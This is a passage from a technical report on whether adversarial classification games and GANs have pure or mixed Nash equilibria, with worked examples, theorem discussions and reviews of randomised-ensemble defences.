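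The other main case is the class of all measurable functions, which is convex. The networks of one architecture are not a convex class, but the average of two networks of the same depth is a network with at most twice as many units in each layer, so a class of very wide networks is closer to convex than a class of narrow ones. Bose and colleagues call such sets "almost convex" and regard networks as good candidates for approximating the equilibrium. They do not prove a minimax theorem for networks, and they note that a result in a related setting holds only approximately and only for certain architectures.

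Convex games can also come from simplifying a harder problem. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) studies linear regression with one attacker and several learners. It replaces the learners' losses with an upper bound, and the resulting game has a unique symmetric equilibrium. This result applies to the simplified game, so a modeller has to argue separately that it is close enough to the original. The tests on later emails provide some of that argument for a spam filter with linear scores. These theorems give no comparable guarantee for an image classifier whose accuracy depends on training every layer.

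## Why a game between neural networks can lack a pure equilibrium

The convex games above have a pure equilibrium because each player's cost is convex in that player's own strategy. If this fails for even one player, the game may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose the classifier picks a number $\theta$ and the adversary picks a number $a$, both between −1 and 1. The loss is $(\theta-a)^2$, the squared error of a model that predicts $\theta$ when the adversary sets the true value to $a$.

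If the classifier commits first, the adversary responds with whichever end of the interval is further from $\theta$, and the loss is $(1+|\theta|)^2$. The classifier does best with $\theta=0$, so the min-max value is 1. If the adversary commits first, the classifier copies $a$ and the loss is zero, so the max-min value is 0. The duality gap is 1, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If the players take turns responding to each other from $\theta=0$, the adversary moves to 1, the classifier follows, the adversary moves to −1, the classifier follows again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

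This game satisfies most hypotheses of the pure-strategy theorem: both strategy sets are closed intervals, and the loss is continuous and convex in $\theta$. But the loss is not quasi-concave in $a$. Against $\theta=0$, the adversary earns 1 at either end of the interval and 0 at the midpoint. In the copying game described earlier, both players had this same function as their cost, and every pair of equal numbers was an equilibrium. Here one player's cost has the opposite sign, so none of those pairs is an equilibrium.

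The same thing can happen on the classifier's side. With the loss $4-(\theta-a)^2$, the adversary raises the loss by moving $a$ toward $\theta$, and the classifier lowers it by moving $\theta$ away from $a$. This loss is concave in $a$ but not convex in $\theta$. The min-max value is 4 and the max-min value is 3, so again there is no pure equilibrium.

### What a hidden layer changes

A network's loss generally has both defects. It is not convex in the weights, as the earlier example of two swapped hidden units showed, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same function.

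A linear classifier differs from a network in how the loss responds when the adversary changes a single input. The linear classifier's score rises steadily in one direction, so the loss also rises steadily in one direction. This makes the loss quasi-concave in the input, even though the logistic loss is not concave. If each input counts as a separate player, as in the proof of Brückner and colleagues, the pure-strategy theorem applies. Logistic regression with capped weights therefore has a pure equilibrium on any finite data set.

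Two hidden units are enough to change this. They can compute the score

$$\tfrac12-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=\tfrac12-|x|.$$

Suppose an adversary can move a positive example at $x=0$ by at most 1. The network labels only a short interval around 0 as positive, so the adversary can move the example out of it in either direction. The logistic loss is about 0.47 at 0 and about 0.97 at both −1 and 1. It has two peaks with a dip between them, as $(\theta-a)^2$ does when $\theta=0$.

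Two peaks do not by themselves rule out an equilibrium. The classifier must also be able to exploit the adversary's choice between them.

### Three data points and two classifiers

Meunier and colleagues give a small example in which this happens. Half of the data are negative examples at $x=0$, and the other half are positive examples split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary may move each point by at most 1. There are two classifiers, and each labels an input positive when its score is above zero, so $f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12$ labels inputs below $-\tfrac12$ positive and $f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12$ labels inputs above $\tfrac12$ positive. On unaltered data, $f_1$ misclassifies the examples at 1 and $f_2$ misclassifies those at −1, so each has an error rate of 1/4.

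The adversary can move both outer points to 0, where both classifiers label them negative. This produces an error rate of 1/2 whichever classifier is in use. What remains is the middle point. If it moves to −1, it fools $f_1$ but not $f_2$, and if it moves to 1, it fools $f_2$ but not $f_1$. The error rates are

| | Middle point moves left | Middle point moves right |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
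| $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |

Best responses cycle through all four cells. The adversary goes left against $f_1$, the classifier switches to $f_2$, the adversary goes right, and the classifier switches back. Other attacks that move each point to a single place do not help, because $f_1$ mislabels the middle point only at $-\tfrac12$ or below and $f_2$ mislabels it only at $\tfrac12$ or above, so one of the two classifiers always labels it correctly. The max-min value is therefore 1/2, while the min-max value is 1.

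We can add a third classifier that labels every input negative. (This extension is the author's own calculation, not Meunier and colleagues'.) This classifier is right about the middle point and wrong about the outer points wherever the adversary puts them, so its error rate is 1/2 against every attack.

| | Middle point moves left | Middle point moves right |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
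| Constant | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The constant classifier forms a pure equilibrium with either attack. The adversary cannot gain by switching attacks, because they all do equal damage to this classifier. Switching classifiers does not help either, because no other classifier has an error rate below 1/2 in either column. The min-max value has fallen from 1 to 1/2 and now equals the max-min value.

In another equilibrium, the adversary leaves the middle point alone and moves both outer points onto it. Equal amounts of positive and negative examples then lie at the same point, so no classifier can have an error rate below 1/2. This attack and the constant classifier form an equilibrium in every hypothesis class that contains that classifier, including networks of any architecture whose weights can be zero.

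Whether a pure equilibrium exists thus depends on the hypothesis class. A convex class containing $f_1$ and $f_2$ would also contain the missing classifier, because their average is the constant score $-\tfrac12$. That classifier is not useful, however, because it is wrong half the time on unaltered data, twice as often as $f_1$ or $f_2$.

### An adversary that pays for each attack

A much larger hypothesis class does not guarantee a pure equilibrium either. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) lets the classifier be the sign of any continuous function, which covers ordinary networks of every size. The adversary picks one rule for positive examples and another for negative ones, and each rule maps an input to one point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Both labels can occur anywhere in the input space. The payoff is the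 error rate.

Without further assumptions, this game can have a pure equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves on a line, one for each label. The adversary moves every point towards the boundary as far as its budget allows. This brings the curves closer, but the best boundary stays where it was, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

They call this equilibrium pathological, because the adversary also moves points when doing so achieves nothing, such as points that the classifier already gets wrong or that are too far from the boundary to cross it. They therefore keep the budget but charge the adversary for its attacks. For a classifier $h$ and an attack $\phi$, the payoff becomes

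$$R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Here $R$ is the error rate under attack, and $\Omega$ is either the proportion of examples the adversary moves or the average distance it moves them. The first penalty could represent a limit on the number of queries an attacker can send, and the second resembles the objective of a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner. Neither penalty depends on $h$, so the classifier's best responses do not change. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game with either penalty has no pure equilibrium, however small $\lambda$ is.

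The proof concerns a strip of inputs just on the positive side of the boundary. The adversary's best response moves every positive example in this strip across the boundary, or exactly onto it if the penalty is for distance, because turning a correct answer into an error gains the adversary more than the penalty takes away. It leaves the negative examples in place because the classifier already misclassifies them. The strip then contains only negative examples, so the classifier would do better to label it negative. Hence no classifier is a best response to the best attack on it. Without the penalty, the adversary can refill the strip with positive examples from further away, as happens with the two bell curves.

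This argument requires a boundary, which a constant classifier lacks. Suppose 90% of the examples at every input are positive and the classifier labels everything positive. No attack can cause another error, so the adversary leaves the data alone to avoid the penalty. The constant classifier is the best one for unaltered data, so this is a pure equilibrium for every $\lambda$. By the author's own check, the theorem therefore needs an exception for data on which a constant classifier is optimal. This exception does not cover most classification tasks of practical interest.

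Pinot and colleagues draw two conclusions that go further than the theorem. The first is that the max-min value is always strictly below the min-max value, so an attack designed to work against every classifier is never as good as one tailored to a known classifier. The theorem alone does not establish this, because an equilibrium can also fail to exist when the two values are equal but one player has no strategy that attains them.

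The second conclusion is that no deterministic classifier, including one from adversarial training, can be optimal against every attack. Retraining a classifier against its current worst attack always makes a different attack possible. Still, the theorem does not rule out a deterministic classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate of all deterministic classifiers.

### Generators that cannot match their data

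Another well-known game between two networks shows the same dependence on what each player is able to compute. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator $G$ turns random noise $Z$ into artificial samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell them from real samples $X$. The game is zero-sum, with the generator minimising and the discriminator maximising an objective $V(G,D)$. In the original version,

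$$V(G,D)=\mathbb{E}[\log D(X)]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(Z)))].$$

If some generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, there is a pure equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. As in the three-point game, one player's constant strategy leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) points out that this case has little practical value. The data are a finite set of training samples, and a generator that reproduces their distribution has only memorised them. Most successful GANs also restrict the generator in ways that prevent exact reproduction.

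Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore study generators that cannot match the data. In their main theorem, the data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma>1$ in every direction. The generator is linear, $G(z)=Wz+u$, and its input is standard normal noise. A cap on $W$ prevents it from stretching the noise in any direction, so its samples are always less spread out than the data. They prove that there is no pure equilibrium for three kinds of GAN:

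- The original GAN and a broad family of relatives called f-GANs, if the discriminator can be any function and the noise has as many dimensions as the data.
- The second-order Wasserstein GAN, which measures how far apart the real and artificial distributions are by the squared distance needed to move one onto the other. If the discriminator is quadratic, there is not even a local equilibrium, meaning that some player can always gain by a small change.
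- The first-order Wasserstein GAN in one dimension, which uses plain distance instead.

In the last case, the objective is $\mathbb{E}[D(X)]-\mathbb{E}[D(G(Z))]$, and the slope of $D$ must be at most 1 in absolute value. The generator closest to the data has $u=0$ and $W=1$ or $-1$, and any equilibrium would have to use it. Since the real samples are more spread out, the discriminator's best response is $D(x)=|x|$, up to an added constant, which gives high scores to samples far from zero. But the generator can then do better by increasing $u$, which moves all its samples far away from the data. Its possible gain is unlimited, so the closest generator is never part of an equilibrium.

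The reverse mismatch does allow an equilibrium. Suppose that $\sigma<1$ and the generator cannot shrink the noise, so its samples are always more spread out than the data. The discriminator's best response to the closest generator is $D(x)=-|x|$, which gives high scores to samples near zero. Against this discriminator, the generator does best by keeping its samples centred with the smallest possible spread, as the closest generator already does. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this generator forms an equilibrium in both Wasserstein GANs. So a generator's inability to match the data does not determine whether an equilibrium exists.

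Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested three standard kinds of GAN, training each on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (celebrity faces). After 200,000 generator training steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for 10,000 more. If the two networks had been in equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered the objective further. In all six experiments, the objective quickly fell and the generated images lost their quality completely.

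These networks had not reached an equilibrium, even a local one. Their games may still have had one, because training can miss an equilibrium that exists. The evidence for non-existence comes from the theorem, which covers linear generators and normally distributed data but not the image networks in the experiments. Because an equilibrium may not exist, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker concept, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator can respond to the generator to a limited extent.

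### When the classifier may use any decision rule

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium, as they define it, always exists in a two-label game on Euclidean space where the payoff is the error rate. The classifier may label any measurable set $A$ of inputs positive, whatever its shape, and the rest negative. The adversary may replace the input distribution for each label with any other that it can reach without moving probability mass further than $\varepsilon$. For every data distribution, the min-max and max-min values of this game are equal and both players can attain them.

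The set of all deterministic classifiers is not convex, because averaging two of them gives a randomised classifier that labels some inputs positive with probability one half. However, there is always a deterministic classifier at least as good as this average.

To see why, let a randomised classifier label $x$ positive with probability $g(x)$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, there is a deterministic classifier that labels $x$ positive exactly when $g(x)>t$. The worst attack on a negative example moves it to the reachable point where $g$ is highest, and this point is also the best attack on the deterministic classifier at every threshold. For a positive example, the same holds for the point where $g$ is lowest. The worst-case error rate of the randomised classifier is therefore the average, over all thresholds, of the worst-case error rates of the deterministic ones, so at least one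 deterministic classifier does no worse than the randomised one.

In the three-point game, a coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$ has a worst-case error rate of 3/4. Thresholds below one half give a classifier that labels inputs on both outer sides positive and has a worst-case error rate of 1. Thresholds from one half upwards give the constant classifier, whose error rate is 1/2, so the average is 3/4. The argument helps the classifier only if the hypothesis class contains these deterministic rules. A class with only $f_1$ and $f_2$ contains neither of them, while the class of all measurable rules contains every rule the argument could produce.

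Pydi and Jog use a different method in their own proof. Let $v(A)$ be the probability that a point lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of $A$, so that the adversary can move it into $A$. Then

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

This holds because a point near the union is near at least one of the two sets, and a point near the intersection is near both. Huber and Strassen's 1973 results on robust statistical tests use this inequality where other minimax theorems use convexity. For more general spaces in which any two points have a midpoint, Pydi and Jog prove that the two values are equal, but not that an optimal decision rule exists. Their proofs therefore establish only approximate equilibria for these spaces, although their introduction claims exact ones.

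Their results also give the value of the game. If both labels are equally common, it is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

$D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest proportion of mass that can be left in pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart when all the positive mass is matched with all the negative mass. If two paired points are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, and the classifier must get one of them wrong. In the three-point data, every positive example is at distance 1 from the negative ones. So when the budget is at least 1/2, $D_\varepsilon$ is 0 and the value of the game is 1/2.

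In this theorem, a pure strategy allows the adversary to divide the mass at one point between several places, which amounts to moving the point at random. The equilibrium can depend on this division, as a calculation made for this report shows. Suppose the three data points stay the same but the budget falls from 1 to 0.6. The adversary can send half of the negative mass at 0 to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and move the two outer points to the same places. Both places then contain equal amounts of positive and negative mass, so no classifier has an error rate below 1/2. The constant classifier attains this rate, and together with the attack it forms the equilibrium that Pydi and Jog's theorem guarantees.

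An adversary that must send each point to a single place cannot carry out this attack. The outer points stay at least 0.8 apart, so the adversary can make the middle point coincide with at most one of them. The classifier can label the place where they coincide negative and the other outer point positive, which leaves an error rate of at most 1/4. But any classifier that commits first still has a worst-case error rate of at least 1/2, because an adversary that knows the classifier can do as much damage by sending a point to one well-chosen place as by spreading it over several. The gap between the two values is 1/4, so there is no pure equilibrium even when the classifier may use any measurable rule.

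The non-existence result of Pinot and colleagues applies when the adversary has both a budget and a penalty, although Pydi and Jog, who contrast it with their own theorem, describe the penalty as replacing the budget. The two results do not conflict, because Pydi and Jog's adversary incurs no penalty, and the example of the two bell curves has a pure equilibrium without one. With a penalty, the threshold argument fails. Against a randomised classifier, the adversary incurs the full penalty for an attack that may succeed only some of the time, so a randomised classifier can do better than every deterministic one.

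### Networks of one fixed structure

Gao and colleagues state in their introduction, without proving it there, that Nash equilibria "do not exist" when the classifier is a network of fixed structure. The non-existence theorems above do not prove this either, since Pinot and colleagues let the classifier use the sign of any continuous function and Farnia and Ozdaglar study a different game. Given the results above, the statement is too strong as a general claim about pure equilibria, but it is correct that they need not exist.

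One kind of counterexample is an ideal case that Gao and colleagues mention, in which some network of the given structure labels every training example correctly even after the worst permitted change. Its error rate is zero against every attack, so no other network can do better and no attack can do more damage. The network therefore forms a pure equilibrium with any attack. Gao and colleagues cite a proof that such robust classifiers exist when examples with different labels are far enough apart, but this doesn't settle whether a network of a particular size can represent one.

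The three-point data with a budget of 0.6 show that a pure equilibrium can also fail to exist when the classifier is a network with at least one hidden layer of piecewise-linear units, capped weights and logistic loss. This game satisfies both compactness and continuity. The calculation is again the author's own.

A network with all its weights at zero gives every input a score of 0, so its loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, against every attack. No network has a lower worst-case loss. If the adversary splits the middle point as before, positive and negative mass balance at both places, so the average logistic loss is at least $\log 2$ whatever scores the network gives. For any fixed network, some attack that sends each point to a single place causes at least as much loss as this split. The min-max value is therefore $\log 2$.

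Now suppose that the adversary commits first to an attack that sends each point to a single place. Let the left, middle and right points end up at $l$, $m$ and $r$. If the network's score is a small multiple $\delta$ of some function $g$, its loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\delta}{8}\big(g(l)+g(r)-2g(m)\big).$$

The network can achieve a loss below $\log 2$ if it can compute a function that makes the bracket positive. If $m$ is not halfway between $l$ and $r$, then either $g(x)=x$ or $g(x)=-x$ works. If $m$ is halfway between them, both make the bracket zero, but a single hidden unit can compute $g(x)=\max(0,x-m)$, which makes the bracket $r-m$. This is positive because the outer points cannot meet. The network can therefore get below $\log 2$ against every such attack. Since the strategy sets are compact and the loss is continuous, the max-min value is also below $\log 2$, so there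 is no pure equilibrium.

Without the hidden layer, the classifier is linear. If the adversary leaves the data unchanged, the middle point is halfway between the outer ones, and no linear classifier does better than one with zero weights. Zero weights and unchanged data are then best responses to each other, so logistic regression has a pure equilibrium on these data. Adding a single hidden unit destroys this equilibrium, even though adding the constant classifier to the earlier game created one.

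With a budget of 1, networks of every size have a pure equilibrium, including those that have none on the same data with a budget of 0.6. The adversary can move both outer points to 0, where the labels balance, so no network can get its loss below $\log 2$ and zero weights are again a best response. The stronger claim is not needed for Gao and colleagues' theorem about games in which the classifier moves first, or for the existence of mixed equilibria when the training set is finite.

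## The case for randomised strategies

Convex games guarantee an equilibrium by restricting the models. Randomising instead enlarges the players' choices, so the classifier picks a probability distribution over models and the adversary picks one over attacks. The strongest argument for this approach is that it covers networks of any architecture, every data distribution and even the 0/1 loss.

It works because an expected loss is linear in the probabilities. Suppose the classifier draws its parameters $\theta$ from a distribution $\mu$, and the altered data follow a distribution $Q$. The payoff is

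$$L(\mu,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

If the classifier tosses a coin to choose between two distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, its expected loss is the average of the two expected losses, however irregularly $\ell$ depends on the weights. Averaging two weight vectors can produce a useless network, as the swapped hidden units showed, but mixing two distributions only randomises between networks the classifier could already draw. The expected loss also averages when the adversary mixes two distributions, so $L$ is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's distribution while the other's is fixed. A linear function is both convex and concave, so $L$ has the convex-concave structure that minimax theorems require.

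### Equal values for every hypothesis class

Glicksberg's theorem gives a mixed equilibrium if the training set is finite, the weights are capped and the loss is continuous. Meunier and colleagues remove most of these conditions. Their loss must be measurable, lie between 0 and some maximum $M$, and be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning it may jump up at a point but not down. The classifier may choose from all networks of a given architecture, with or without a cap on the weights.

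As described earlier, the adversary's strategy set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ contains every distribution $Q$ that a transport plan can produce from the data distribution $P$ within the adversary's limits. The plan is a joint distribution $\gamma$ over pairs of original and altered examples, and it describes where the probability mass moves.

The set is convex because the average of two valid plans is a valid plan. It is also compact, meaning that every sequence of distributions in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Here, a sequence of distributions converges if the average of every bounded continuous function converges. To prove compactness, Meunier and colleagues first take a compact region that contains all but an arbitrarily small share of the original data. Since the adversary moves nothing further than $\varepsilon$, the same region enlarged by $\varepsilon$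 contains all but that share of the altered data, whatever the attack. Prokhorov's theorem then guarantees convergent subsequences. The limit is still a permitted attack because the plans also converge along a subsequence, and their limit moves nothing further than $\varepsilon$.

Ky Fan's minimax theorem, which Bose and colleagues also used, completes the proof. It requires compactness and upper semicontinuity only for the player who maximises, so the classifier's side needs neither. The result is

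$$\inf_\mu\max_{Q} L(\mu,Q)=\max_{Q}\inf_\mu L(\mu,Q).$$

The duality gap is therefore zero for every hypothesis class. An adversary that commits without seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one that knows the classifier's probabilities. The adversary always has an optimal strategy, and the classifier can get arbitrarily close to the common value, so a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium exists for every $\delta>0$.

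### When no mixture is the best one

An exact equilibrium also requires a mixture that attains the lowest adversarial risk. Meunier and colleagues show that one exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that it never jumps up at a limit. Both conditions hold if the weights are capped and the loss is continuous. They also hold for a finite list of classifiers, with any loss the theorem allows.

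The 0/1 loss can violate this condition. Meunier and colleagues count an error whenever $y f_\theta(x)\le 0$, so a score of zero counts as an error for either label. Suppose half the data are positive examples at $x=0$, the other half are negative examples spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the attack budget is 1/2. The classifier's score is $\theta-x$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 2. The worst attack moves every positive example up to 1/2 and every negative example down by 1/2.

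If $\theta$ is slightly above 1/2, the classifier gets all the positive examples right and only a few negative ones wrong. As $\theta$ falls towards 1/2, the error rate falls towards zero. But at $\theta=1/2$ the positive examples get a score of exactly zero, and the error rate jumps to 1/2. No single $\theta$ has an error rate of zero, and neither does any mixture. The same attack is the worst one for every $\theta$, so the error rate of a mixture is an average of positive numbers.

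Counting a score of zero as correct would solve the classifier's problem, but the loss would then lose the upper semicontinuity in the input that the proof needs for the adversary. This matters little in practice, because approximate equilibria exist for any tolerance.

### What randomising can gain

Without an adversary, or against an attack fixed in advance, a mixture can't have a lower error rate than its best member, because its error rate is an average of its members' rates. Letting the classifier randomise therefore leaves the max-min value unchanged. By the theorem, the best mixtures lower the min-max value to this max-min value. So the most a defender can gain by randomising is the duality gap of the game where only the adversary may randomise.

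In the three-point game with only $f_1$ and $f_2$, this gap is 1/4, which equals the gain from choosing between them by coin toss. Randomising gains nothing if examples with different labels are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because labelling each input by its nearest class then prevents every error.

For two classifiers with adversarial error rates $R_1$ and $R_2$, the effect of a fair coin is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the proportion of examples on which the adversary can fool either classifier, but not both with the same altered input. On these examples the coin halves the adversary's chance of success. On all others, the mixture does exactly as well as its members do on average. Its error rate is therefore

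$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}-\frac{p}{2},$$

and it beats the better of the two classifiers only if $p>|R_1-R_2|$. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, which makes $p$ small. A useful mixture needs members that are about equally robust but have different weaknesses.

### Finding a mixture in practice

Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for weighting $L$ fixed classifiers. In each round it finds the worst attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss on the attacked data, and shifts probability away from classifiers with high losses. If the attack search measures every loss to within $\delta$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds has a risk within

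$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the lowest possible. With four classifiers, a loss of at most 1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.04.

The attack is the computationally hard step, because finding the change that fools as many members as possible is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. Meunier and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, which replaces the worst input with a smooth average over randomly altered inputs, giving more weight to damaging ones. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely this average approximates the maximum. But their bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$, and their image experiments used $\alpha=0.001$. Even with $M=1$ the factor is $e^{1000}$, so the bound is too loose to guarantee a small sampling error at that setting.

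In a test with two-dimensional data and ten linear classifiers, the best mixture was strictly more robust than the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2. A harder test in 2021 used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet18 networks, a standard image architecture, with a budget of 8/255. They repeatedly attacked the current mixture, updated one randomly chosen network on the attacked images, and from time to time adjusted the networks' probabilities. This procedure has no convergence guarantee. With one network, it reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

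The mixtures improved robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, by just over one percentage point, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, while three networks took about eight times as long and four took about twelve. Meunier and colleagues ran each setting only twice, kept the better run, and chose when to stop training by checking robustness on the test images. They acknowledge that it is difficult to draw precise conclusions.

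Their results also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. Under a 20-step attack, a mixture of five networks appeared most robust at epoch 198 of training. Under a stronger attack, its accuracy was 45.3% at epoch 198 and 47.6% at epoch 101. This 2.3-point difference is larger than the gain from randomising.

A year earlier, Pinot and colleagues had reported a far larger gain on CIFAR-10, with 0.55 accuracy under attack compared with 0.42 for adversarial training. Later work gives reason to treat such figures with caution. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write that existing methods for building these mixtures had proved more vulnerable than their inventors claimed, which cast major doubt on whether they work. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* calls for better training algorithms and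 recalls that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences of the time, partly by showing that randomness in some of them had only made the attacker's gradients unreliable. A defence can look robust because the attack on it is poor, and this risk is greater for mixtures because the best attack on them is so hard to find. These findings count against particular ways of training mixtures but do not affect the theorem, which concerns the best possible mixture rather than those found so far.

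### A gradient attack and a random shift

The theorem does not describe what an equilibrium looks like. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, work one out for a simpler game with two labels and a fixed classifier $f$. The attacker adds a vector $a(x)$ to the input $x$, and the defender adds a vector $v$, each of length at most $\varepsilon$. The defender has to use the same $v$, or the same distribution of $v$, for all inputs. The attacker wins if the two changes together flip the label, which Pal and Vidal determine using a linear approximation of $f$ around each input.

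The attacker does best by moving directly against the classifier's gradient:

$$a(x)=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

This is the Fast Gradient Method (FGM). In a linear model the effects of the two changes simply add up, so this attack is the best one whatever the defender does. The defender can then look for the shift that protects the most inputs. A shift $v$ protects $x$ if

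$$\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\big(f(x)+\nabla f(x)^\top v\big)\ge\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

If several shifts protect the same number of inputs, the defender picks one at random. Pal and Vidal call this a version of randomised smoothing, a defence that normally adds Gaussian noise to the input. They prove that the defender's strategy forms an equilibrium with FGM.

Pal and Vidal note that the defender does equally well without randomising, by always using one of the best shifts. One attack is best against every defence, and a defender facing a fixed attack gains nothing by randomising. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium, which results from the linear approximation. In practice, a defender should fit the shift to the classifier instead of using noise that does not depend on it.

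The approximation is accurate only if no data lie within $2\varepsilon$ of a bend in the decision boundary. Pal and Vidal consider this reasonable for networks with piecewise-linear units because the bends have zero volume. But the region within $2\varepsilon$ of a bend has positive volume, and in a large network it could contain much of the data.

They tested the defence on all 45 pairs of classes in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The table shows the average of what they call approximate accuracy. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the multi-step attack commonly used in adversarial training.

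| Attack | Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| FGM | None | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| FGM | Smoothing | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| PGD | None | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| PGD | Smoothing | 94.0% | 90.3% |

The defence helps against both attacks, and FGM does more damage than PGD, as the theory predicts. But multi-step attacks like PGD usually do more damage than single-step attacks like FGM, so the reverse order here may reflect the linear approximation more than the behaviour of the networks.

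### Could one larger model do as well?

Developers usually deploy one network, not a distribution over all possible weights. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) reject such distributions because they are impractical and do not exactly correspond to the problem practitioners set out to solve.

A defender can randomise without using every possible weight vector. In a related game, *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) finds an optimal defence that draws at random from a family of threshold classifiers. This family is so simple that it cannot label even two points in all four possible ways, but the defender does no worse when restricted to it. A small mixture also takes little compute to run because it uses only one network per input. Dbouk and Shanbhag give this as a reason for the interest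 in such mixtures.

A deeper objection is that a deterministic model from a larger class may do just as well. With two labels, the threshold argument from the previous section shows that for every randomised classifier, some deterministic one is at least as robust in terms of error rate. If the randomised classifier is a mixture of networks, the deterministic one is a weighted vote, which labels an input positive when the networks in favour have enough total probability. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023), which addresses conflicting findings on this question, describes the class that contains the deterministic replacement, both for mixtures and for classifiers that add noise to their inputs or parameters. This is compatible with the claim of Pinot and colleagues that a randomised classifier can outperform any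 deterministic one, because their adversary is penalised for each attack.

Another advantage of deterministic models is that they always give the same input the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) considers this desirable for critical decisions and shows how to achieve it for classifiers that add random noise. The developer draws a number of noise vectors once and reuses them for every input. With enough vectors, the resulting deterministic classifier is, with high probability, almost as robust as the original. Consistency also matters if an attacker can try more than once. The game in which mixtures do well allows only one attempt, but if the attacker has five and the mixture draws a new network for each, an altered input that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once with probability 31/32.

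However, a vote has to run every network on every input, while a mixture runs only one per input. The threshold argument also applies only to two labels. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) observe that much of the theory has this limitation and use graph theory to study problems with more than two.

With three labels, a randomised classifier can have a lower worst-case error rate than every deterministic one, however large the hypothesis class. If three equally common examples, each with its own label, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, an adversary with a budget of 0.55 can move any two to the midpoint between them. It cannot move all three to the same point, because the centre is about 0.58 from each corner. A deterministic classifier gets at least one of the two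 examples wrong at each midpoint, so it can protect at most one of the three, and its worst-case error rate is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can give each of the two possible labels probability 1/2 wherever two examples can meet, and the correct label everywhere else that an example can reach, which makes its worst-case error rate 1/2. Pydi and Jog's theorem that a deterministic classifier always suffices for two labels therefore does not extend to three, and most image classifiers have more than two.

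### How one network can stand in for a mixture

Gidel and colleagues answer the practical objection differently, by keeping a single network for each player and asking how much of a mixture it can represent. They start from the fact that a payoff can be irregular as a function of the weights but simple as a function of the models those weights produce. In a Wasserstein GAN, for example, the payoff is linear in the discriminator's scores and linear in the distribution of generated samples.

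Suppose both players start with small networks of $q$ parameters. If the players may use any average of the small networks' functions and any mixture of their output distributions, the strategy sets become convex, and a standard minimax theorem gives the game a value. Gidel and colleagues show that about $q/\epsilon^2$ small networks, ignoring constants and logarithms, are enough to get within $\epsilon$ of this value.

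One larger network can replace all $K$ smaller ones. Averaging their functions requires only more width, which is why Bose and colleagues call such classes "almost convex". To mix their output distributions, the larger network can use its random input to select which small network produces the sample. Gidel and colleagues' construction for this step requires piecewise-linear units and a one-dimensional random input, and it only approximates the mixture.

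The resulting theorem states that there is a pair of networks with $p$ parameters each such that no opponent with $q$ parameters can gain more than about $\epsilon$ against either. Gidel and colleagues call this a limited-capacity equilibrium. The large network has about $Kq$, or $q^2/\epsilon^2$, parameters, so

$$q\approx\epsilon\sqrt{p}.$$

With a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, this protects only against opponents with around 100 parameters, again ignoring constants and logarithms. An opponent of equal size may still gain much more, which is a considerable weakness if the attacker has as much computing power as the defender.

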